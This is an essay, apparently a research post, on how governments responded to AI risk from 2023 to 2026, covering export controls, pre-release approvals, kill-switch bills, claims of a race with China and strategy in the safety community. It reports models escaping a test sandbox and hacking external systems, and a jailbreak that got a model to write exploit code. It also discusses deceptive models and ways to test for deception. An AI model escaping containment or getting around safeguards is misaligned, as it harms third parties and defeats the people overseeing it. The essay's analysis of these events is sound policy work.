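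Export controls usually stop companies from sending sensitive goods or know-how abroad. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, described this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. The government has not published the letter, so most of what we know about its reasons comes from Anthropic and from officials' remarks to reporters.

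Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors would use such "jailbreaks" to access the model's full abilities.

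Anthropic thought the discovery was minor. It tested older and weaker models, including a competitor's and a Chinese one, and found that several could spot the same flaws and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had obvious reasons to play the problem down, and outsiders can't easily check its tests. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The government had already allowed over 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again.

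Fear of hacking may not be the whole explanation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also notes a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials who wanted to punish the company would have welcomed the Amazon report. But the White House was also pressing OpenAI that month, and it had no comparable quarrel with that company. Most likely, officials were worried about hacking, and bad relations with Anthropic made them quicker to use coercion.

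*Redeploying Fable 5* also points out that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so governments had no standard for when to act. Anthropic proposed asking how much a technique adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's own account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. With an agreed scale, officials might have asked for a fix and left the model on sale. Readers of Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay had suggested something similar nine years earlier.

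In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted this to happen under a law, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Permission in practice

Two weeks later, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected at most a staggered launch. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).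 OpenAI released the model on those terms on 26 June and wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

No law required OpenAI to comply, but it had just watched its main rival lose two products overnight. Conner therefore argues that the "voluntary" system is in practice a licensing system, and writers on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that the order had set up compulsory approval from the start. Lawyers writing for Just Security pointed out that the order invokes no statute, and that courts would quickly stop a licensing scheme without one. But an informal request is much harder to challenge in court, even when a company dares not refuse it.

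The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups from the left and the right wanted it published, and that most open-source developers had not seen it in advance. By mid-October it was still unclear which models it covered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could cut off the British institute's early access, one of the most durable results of 2023.

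These measures affect companies much more than Biden's did. Biden's order could only make a company report, while Trump's officials delayed one model and switched off two others. They also prepared less. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that because officials had been dismissive of the risks, they had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the necessary experts, PYMNTS reports. He called the result an almost "vibes-based" system for deciding what the government would approve. Khan worked for Trump's opponents, but CAISI's testers were already at work when the June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models counted.

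In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written shortly before the June order, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton predicted something like this. They are sceptical of catastrophic forecasts and want governments to build "resilience", for example by helping hospitals and power companies find and fix weaknesses in their software. Resilience takes money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government finds difficult. They warned that officials who neglected it would end up taking extraordinary action, probably by executive decree against the companies that make AI tools. On this view, the retreat of 2025 is one reason the response of 2026 was so abrupt.

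### When the models got out

Until July the government's fear was that people would use AI to hack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a sealed-off testing environment and, without anyone asking them to, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) records that members of Congress demanded testimony and stricter oversight.

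Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability if a system threatened catastrophic harm. The bill is the clearest proposal in Congress so far to deal specifically with loss of control.

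Lieu and Moran were apparently working on the problem before the intrusion became public, though their bill looks like a response to that warning shot. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, found that the posted draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI confirmed its part in it. The incident then drew attention to their work. The draft covers only incidents outside structured testing. The OpenAI and Anthropic escapes happened during tests, so the same thing could happen again without triggering the bill's emergency powers.

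Other proposals came quickly. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill by six House members that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Moran also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department. On 6 August Lieu said in a CNBC interview that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act that year. Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* calls the bill's chances doubtful, since few proposals on advanced AI had attracted enough bipartisan support to pass both chambers.

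The White House said on 23 July that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the OpenAI incident. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House's framework, finished less than two weeks later, tested for hacking ability. This focus is weak evidence that officials had missed the point, because the June order had already set the subject and a 60-day deadline. Hacking tests also partly test for this kind of escape, since a model must be good at breaking into computers to break out of one. But they would not measure whether a model is inclined to try.

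*Warning Shots* describes the risk that people could reframe, dismiss or overlook a warning that might once have united a country. In this case nobody senior seems to have dismissed the warning. But the AI's escape was also a cybersecurity breach, so officials could easily reframe it as just that.

The proposals that deal most directly with AGI risk came from the left of Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of AI. In November, according to the magazine *Reason*, Casar made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause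 and a ban. Congress has passed none of these proposals, but the bill addresses the safety community's original concern.

### Does attention come in bursts?

*Risk Awareness Moments* (Guest, 2023) named the kind of change many people were hoping for in April 2023. Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, defined a risk awareness moment as a point after which the people who matter are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that "extreme measures" become possible, though not inevitable. These measures include national regulation, unilateral action by a country's security officials, and agreements between countries or companies. An AI failure could cause such a moment, as could something social, such as a popular book.

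Different groups can reach this point at different times, and some may never reach it, for example if takeoff is too fast. If the trigger is an AI that looks very powerful or has already caused a disaster, there may be little time left before AI can cause an existential catastrophe.

Guest deliberately left open whether attention arrives in bursts, though people sometimes take this to mean that it does. The concept works just as well if concern builds up slowly, so the two ideas need to be assessed separately.

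White House interest came in bursts. It jumped after ChatGPT, fell when the presidency changed hands, and jumped again after Mythos. The states and the EU fit this pattern much less well. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and the state enacted a weaker one in 2025. New York and Illinois followed, each requiring slightly more than the last. Legislators were moving at their ordinary pace, and they had started most of this work before Mythos existed.

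The definition itself fits less well. A moment "after which" concern is high enough suggests a threshold that people cross once, but American officials came somewhere near it in 2023 and then a new president with different priorities took over. The government did take an extreme measure in June 2026, switching off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This fits well with one of Guest's examples of extreme measures, unilateral action by national security officials. But the officials responsible were worried about software flaws, not extreme risks.

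Guest also gave three reasons why people who fully understood the danger might still not do enough. They might be unable to act well in the time available, they might think AI's benefits were worth the risk, or countries might fail to cooperate because each expected the other to cheat. Khan's complaint about missing preparation is an example of the first. The June order, which begins by refusing to "stifle" innovation, is an example of the second. The shelved May signing reflects a version of the third, since fear of China nearly stopped even a voluntary review. All three appeared while officials had a much smaller danger in mind, and there is little reason to expect them to matter less when the danger is larger.

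Some people in AI governance read the summer of 2026 in a similar way. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that Fable 5 opened "a brief window of attention" while policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks, and that people in the field should focus on persuading them. The writer does advocacy work and admits a stake in the conclusion. But the post also says that about ten civil society organisations that privately believed in existential risk from AI had co-signed a policy document that did not mention a single risk, and officials can't be blamed for that.

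## Did the feared harms of government attention come about?

Advocates who now urge officials to talk about extinction are doing what the older norm discouraged. By December 2026, governments had been paying serious attention to AI for almost four years, long enough to compare what they did with what cautious people had feared. But it is hard to separate the causes of what they did, because the American limits on chip sales to China, the release of ChatGPT and the scientists' warnings all came between October 2022 and May 2023.

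### Did warnings start a race?

Washington came closest to the feared government race in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members approved the commission's report. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) lists the program first among ten key recommendations. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

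Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. When the interviewer asked about losing control, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. He had heard the warning but worried more about China. In Grace's game, he sounds like a player who thinks the chance of disaster is well below 45 percent.

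The commission offered little evidence of a race. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's 793-page full report, all in passages recommending that America build it. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but nothing in the report supported that claim. The report also described OpenAI as "a closed model" and referred to a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3". These mistakes suggest that the commissioners picked up the idea of AGI from general talk in Washington, not from a close reading of the safety literature.

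Some of that talk came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI. His essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) argued that China's leaders would eventually grasp what AGI meant, and that the survival of free countries depended on building it before China did. He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to stay ahead. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

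Aschenbrenner recognized the danger of losing control, but he used it to argue for speed rather than caution. He thought a comfortable lead would allow America to slow down near the end and get safety right. One effective altruist, who had spent the day crying about the commission's proposal, wrote that "we contributed to this", reasoning that many important people had read Aschenbrenner.

That may be right, but the evidence is mostly timing. The essay came out five months before the commission's report, but Kuiken did not mention it to Axios. The Manhattan Project comparison was also older than the essay. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman used it in 2017 when he asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars for OpenAI, saying that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

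The government has done much less than the commission asked. None of the public recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) repeats the call for an AGI programme, although one recommendation on advanced technology is classified. The closest match is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and says that America is in a race for dominance in AI, but it never mentions AGI. It tells the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories so that AI can speed up research on at least 20 problems, in fields such as fusion and semiconductors. The work depends on funding from Congress.

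### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most influential Chinese policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was imminent, and the country's leaders had not made it a national target. The leaders wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke said that American companies were instead racing each other, and were using the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

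Later Chinese policy mostly fits this description. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not refer to AGI, according to Transformer, which based much of its account on a paper its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Zhipu, a Chinese company that wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

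Both accounts rely heavily on public documents, and a secret programme would not appear in them. Kuiken gave this as a reason to hurry, telling his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time. Still, a programme on the scale of the American companies' would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Chinese leaders could also change their minds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the claim that it is already racing becomes widely believed. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the claim a "dangerous fiction" for the same reason.

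If there is no Chinese race to AGI, warnings about AGI can't have caused one. They could still have made American policy more hostile.

### Who taught Washington to fear losing?

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon began using these fears in policy arguments that didn't depend on a theory of catastrophic risk. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found Google and Anthropic using similar language about competition.

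But some people in the Biden administration took such theories seriously. Transformer cites a *Wired* report that traced the October 2022 chip controls to a few people from CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry about China in particular, and what it would gain by reaching AGI first.

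Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, three ideas became popular among officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spent years developing versions of the last two. This is the best evidence for the attention hazard, since officials took ideas meant to explain the danger as reasons to stay ahead. It also undermines the case for working quietly, because the people closest to the chip controls were respected experts inside government, as supporters of the quiet approach had wanted, rather than alarmists campaigning in public.

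It is uncertain how much difference they made. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, mainly because it feared Chinese economic and military power, so officials might well have imposed some controls even with no interest in AGI. Chip controls are also an odd kind of racing, because they slow the other side down. The controls probably did damage trust. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that American experts think they have made it harder to work with China on governing AI. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that network's role.

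The Trump administration provides a rough test of whether talk of a race with China depends on believing that AGI is near, because several of its officials did not believe this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The race talk continued, but the goal was now for the world to run on American chips and software. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was still worried about China, but its concern was that American businesses would come to depend on cheap Chinese models, as small telephone companies once depended on Huawei's equipment. Evidently American politicians can fear losing to China without anyone warning them about superintelligence.

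The administration's most troubling statement came from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. According to Lawfare, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Safety researchers had spent two decades getting people to take alignment seriously, and Hegseth used the word correctly but still chose speed. If the researchers had kept quiet, he wouldn't have used the word, but he probably would have made the same decision.

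### Did AI safety become a partisan issue?

The fear of politicisation was partly justified. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay comparing supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition, the sincere campaigners who won the alcohol ban and the smugglers who profited from it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules to suit themselves. "Doomer" also became a common insult for people who talked about extinction.

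AI companies and investors then spent money to influence AI policy. During the fight over SB 1047 in California, Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website to tell residents that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda. Meta set up two super PACs to influence state politics. When Senator Sanders discussed international cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists at a Capitol Hill panel, the head of an advocacy group that Meta funds linked the call for regulation to Chinese propaganda.

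Voters have not divided in the same way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. It is less clear whether Congress has divided. A Democrat and a Republican cowrote the AI Kill Switch Act, and senators of both parties voted to protect state AI laws, but the proposed ban on superintelligence came from the left.

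People in the poll may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, electricity bills or children's homework, and those who agree with a statement may not care enough to change their vote. The parties could also divide over AI later. One person in the safety community has suggested that if AI replaces office workers first, the losses will fall mainly on Democratic voters, while Republican voters benefit for a few years. The parties would then have opposite interests in regulation.

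For now the main conflict seems to be between much of the industry and the people who want to restrict it, and both parties are divided over it. Democrats passed SB 1047, for example, and a Democratic governor vetoed it.

In one sense the warnings did cause this conflict, because nobody would raise $100 million to defeat rules that hadn't been proposed. But companies would probably have fought any costly rule, including one about copyright or privacy. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 because of what it would have required of them, whatever they thought of the theory behind it. Staying silent would have avoided the fight only because there would have been no law to fight over.

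The leading companies' later conduct counts against the accusation of regulatory capture, though this accusation is harder to dismiss because Altman did ask the Senate for a licensing system in 2023. If the companies had wanted heavy rules to protect themselves from competition, they would have had little reason to oppose SB 1047 or to fund super PACs against new regulation. Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation, and it suffered more from government power in June 2026 than any of its rivals.

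### Did governments regulate clumsily?

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that governments do harm when they respond to a new technology with "extraordinary" measures. They count a measure as more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has occurred.
- It falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
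- It avoids the normal process of making law and relies on emergency powers or executive orders.

Their best historical example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. In the 1990s American officials feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in "back door" so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online shopping and banking came to depend on encryption.

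Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that such measures will keep growing. Uranium enrichment gave governments a physical bottleneck to control, but the core techniques of AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, officials would have to restrict each new model, then models that anyone can download, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of the first step where they would stop.

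The export controls on Claude Fable 5, imposed a few weeks after the essay appeared, have all three features. Officials acted on a harm that had not happened, against the maker of the tool, in a letter they never published. Caution about AI contributed, since Anthropic's own warnings about hacking had alerted officials, but the company's quarrel with the Pentagon probably contributed too.

The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is different from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its makers don't anticipate. He thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that he never specifies the restrictions he has in mind, which is a fair complaint.

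But their comparison with encryption has a weakness. An encryption method can be short enough to print on a T-shirt, while training one of the best AI models takes a huge data centre full of chips that only a few companies can make. Governments therefore have something physical to control before a model exists, if not afterwards. The essay is also about people misusing AI. Its main remedy, resilience, would hinder both a hacker and an AI system that had escaped, but it would do much less to stop companies from building a system that nobody could control.

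Other critics say that attention to extinction drew regulation away from harms that are already happening. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for setting up taskforces on frontier AI while protections for workers and limits on algorithmic surveillance still depended on inadequate laws. The EU's record gives this some support, since the delay the Commission proposed in 2025 covered rules on uses such as hiring but not the duties on the most powerful models. But the Commission was responding to complaints from businesses, and there is no sign that concern about extinction played a part. The United States had no comprehensive law on AI in hiring or surveillance before 2023, so it is hard to argue that the warnings displaced one.

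Over the whole period, weak rules have been much more common than harmful ones. Most of what governments produced was voluntary, and the binding rules mainly required companies to report or publish information. People who feared clumsy regulation were right about June 2026, but that was one episode, and the government reversed it in less than three weeks.

### Did the warnings speed AI up?

The warnings may have done the most harm outside government. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (*Palladium*, 2025), Ben Landau-Taylor argued that people who feared superintelligence had spread the belief that it was achievable and immensely powerful, and that this belief inspired ambitious people to found OpenAI and other leading AI companies. He thought those who feared superintelligence were now making the same mistake with governments.

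The part about companies has strong support. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took it seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but his account broadly fits the history. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the following year. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

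The pattern then repeated. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Researchers alarmed by the speed of OpenAI's progress left to found Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models. Each founder could believe that AGI was dangerous and still conclude that the world would be safer if their own company built it first. Yudkowsky has condemned the launch of OpenAI, so he accepts that it did great damage, but he blames the founders for how they responded to the danger.

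It is much harder to work out how far this sped AI up, but somebody would very likely have built large language models anyway. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. Neural networks had started winning image-recognition contests by 2012, before Bostrom's book, and Google and Facebook were already hiring researchers to work on them. In 2017 a team at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while trying to improve translation.

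On the other hand, Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT and kept it from the public. OpenAI made a very large bet on scaling up language models, and ChatGPT pushed the other companies to hurry. Without OpenAI, the present competition might have begun a few years later, though nobody can say how many. People who thought safety research needed more time would have valued those years. But founders who had read the warnings brought safety teams into their companies, and a race between people who had never heard of the problem could have been worse. This benefit is real, but it doesn't clearly outweigh the lost time.

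Landau-Taylor's prediction about governments has been less accurate. After four years of warnings, the US government has not started a project to build AGI, and the Chinese government shows few signs of wanting one. A founder who believes he is the safest person to build a dangerous machine needs only a few rich backers, whereas a president has to get the money from Congress and persuade voters who mostly want AI to slow down. But officials find the reasoning just as tempting. Kuiken's preference for an American AGI over a Chinese one is almost the same as Altman's preference for anybody but Google.

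The old norm therefore focused on the wrong audience. It discouraged people from alarming governments, while Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays were already reaching investors and engineers who could act on them without anyone's permission.

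## What happens to strategies built on the old expectation?

People who expected no help from governments made plans that didn't need any. Four strategies were common before 2023, and some depended more than others on government inaction.

The most dramatic strategy built on the old expectation was the private pivotal act, a single drastic step, usually taken with powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example in 2022 was an AI that destroys the world's graphics chips, which he offered to illustrate the scale required and not as a plan. A careful team would build the first AGI, use it only for this purpose and gain time to work out how to make AI safe. This makes sense only if nobody with legal authority is going to stop the reckless developers. It also requires governments to be so slow that a private company can do something close to an act of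 war before they intervene. An alert government could stop the plan even if its judgment were poor, and a government that could make Anthropic withdraw its best models in June 2026 would be hard to take by surprise.

People who thought government action on AGI risk was fantastical often relied on influence inside the AI companies. Safety researchers took jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a seat on OpenAI's board. This was reasonable if no regulator was coming. The limits of this approach became obvious in November 2023, when the board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman. Staff and investors revolted, and he was back within five days. Insiders are still valuable when governments act, but now partly because they know what happens inside the companies and regulators mostly don't.

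Purely technical work depended less on government inaction than the other strategies, because somebody has to work out how to control advanced AI whatever governments do. But the expectation affected which solutions seemed useful. If governments do nothing, a safety method has to be cheap enough for competing companies to adopt, whereas a slow and expensive method might be acceptable if governments can require it. Legislators also can't require a reliable test for dangerous behaviour until a researcher has invented one. MIRI, which had treated technical research as its main purpose for two decades, announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would now come first.

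The last strategy was to build a career quietly and wait for a crisis. It worked for some people in 2023 even without a crisis, such as the RAND staff who helped with Biden's executive order. But it assumed that experts would still have their credibility at the decisive moment, and when Trump returned to office, his officials had no obligation to listen to the experts Biden's officials had trusted. By then, people who had spent 2023 waiting for a better opportunity had missed a good chance to influence policy.

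### Should campaigners assume that regulation will come?

In November 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that what he described as the "assumption of an inattentive humanity" had failed, and that substantial regulation would come whether or not the safety community pushed for it. He concluded that people who cared about AI risk should spend less effort on making regulation happen and more on making it good. He favoured cautious policymaking guided by experts over broad public campaigns. He also wanted the community to be choosier about which problems it treated as neglected, since society would probably solve some of them without its help.

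Barnett mainly worried that governments would pass bad laws. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to stop piracy, with strong support from both parties. The act made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even when the copying itself was lawful, and some critics think it discouraged encryption research. Barnett expected AI law to go wrong in similar ways, with legislators hurrying to fix a real problem in a technology they didn't fully understand.

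On one point he was much more optimistic than most of his readers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him that he didn't expect governments to adopt any testing system that would still work on a deceptive AI, meaning one that behaves well because it knows that people are testing it. Barnett thought they would. Officials often listen to well-informed experts, he argued, AI would improve gradually enough for researchers to demonstrate the problem on weaker systems, and not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about. He put the chance at 60 to 90 percent that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He gave several examples of what might count:

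- testing the model rigorously in a simulation
- altering its internal numbers to make it "drunk", then questioning it in many different situations
- asking a separate "lie detector" model to judge its answers
- inspecting its internal workings for hidden motives
- making many slightly different copies in the hope that at least one is honest

He didn't claim that any of these was foolproof, only that regulators would take sensible precautions and tighten them as evidence accumulated.

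As of December 2026, the forecast has eight years left, and no American law meets it. California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires developers to report an incident if a model deceives them to get around their controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But Barnett predicted a duty to look for deception, and SB 53 only requires developers to report it when somebody notices it. The New York and Illinois laws don't require tests for deception either, and the federal government's voluntary tests measure hacking ability. Still, no American law mentioned the problem in 2023, and eight years is plenty of time for a state to add such tests. Barnett's post doesn't make clear whether a state law would count. If it would, the lower half of his range still looks reasonable. If the law must come from Congress, even 60 percent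 seems high, because Congress has passed no law on the most capable models.

Barnett's advice is harder to assess than his forecast because it depends on what "by default" means. He inferred from the timing of the 2023 response that impressive language models had prompted it, with no special push from effective altruists. But scientists' warnings and people funded by Open Philanthropy had also influenced what governments did that year. Some of what Barnett expected to happen without the safety community was happening partly because of it, so there might have been less regulation if everyone had taken his advice.

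Biden's executive order, the event he mentioned first, lasted less than 15 months. He had also expected rules to become stricter as AI systems became more capable, but for most of 2025 the federal government moved toward looser rules while the systems kept improving. The states and the EU came closer to what he expected. His fear of hasty, harmful regulation has come true once, in the brief ban on Claude Fable 5.

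### A likely response or an adequate one

Barnett's argument is mostly about whether governments will respond, and he acknowledged that they might take aggressive action that did little to reduce the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent without an adequate government response and 20 percent with one. If an adequate response has a 10 percent chance, total risk is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 47 percent. If the chance rises to 40 percent, total risk falls to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38 percent.

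The chance of an adequate response is the chance that governments respond at all, multiplied by the chance that a response is good enough. Here are three cases:

| | Chance governments respond | Chance a response is adequate | Chance of an adequate response | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old expectation | 25% | 40% | 10% | 47% |
| Governments always respond, just as well | 100% | 40% | 40% | 38% |
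| Governments always respond, but worse | 100% | 10% | 10% | 47% |

In the last case, the old expectation of inaction turns out to be completely wrong, but the many new laws, summits and institutes leave the total risk the same as before.

The same model offers some support for Barnett's advice. Suppose campaigners could raise the chance that a response is adequate from 10 to 40 percent. If governments respond only a quarter of the time, this lowers total risk by about 2 percentage points. If they always respond, it lowers total risk by 9. The same improvement in policy therefore reduces risk about four times as much when governments are certain to act. But the model assumes that an inadequate response does no harm, even though one that started a race between governments could push the risk above 50 percent.

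People who never thought attention was the hard part would dispute the 20 percent figure instead. If catastrophe is still 45 percent likely after the best response that governments would realistically attempt, raising the chance of that response from 10 to 40 percent lowers total risk only from 49.5 to 48 percent. One reader of Barnett's post took roughly this view. The reader found the recent regulatory moves only slightly encouraging, because nobody understood AI systems as well as engineers normally understand a dangerous machine before they switch it on. Until someone did, the reader thought, little short of a halt would be reassuring. The reader guessed that the disagreement was mainly about how hard it is to align AI with human goals and less about how competent governments are.

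Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that, as of August 2025, governments had produced nothing close to a serious response. Policymakers in Washington often told them that the companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry told them that regulation would fix things. They were especially galled by Google's chief executive, who had said that the underlying risk was fairly high but that the higher it got, the more likely humanity was to rally and prevent a catastrophe.

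Schubert warned of this danger when he said that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves. The expectation that leaders would cope with AI was a hypothesis on an internet forum in 2013, but by 2025 it was a reason for the head of one of the world's largest AI developers to carry on. In June 2025, an adviser told Yudkowsky and Soares that Congress, with some important exceptions, didn't seem to believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. A politician who thinks companies are racing to build better chatbots can support winning that race without being reckless.

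Members of Congress have since proposed a shutdown law and a ban on superintelligence, so the verdict would have to be milder today, but Congress has passed neither. A better objection is that the standard doesn't count partial success. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, and against that aim audits, incident reports and testing institutes count for almost nothing. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent, or that careful testing would catch most dangerous systems, can find the same laws useful. This disagreement depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like, so better evidence about governments would not settle it.

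### Was the silence a mistake?

Soares doubted in 2022 that even a warning shot would make governments behave sanely. By 2025 he thought the safety community had contributed to the problem by failing to tell officials what it believed. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged people to say what they actually thought "loudly and often", especially if they worked in policy.

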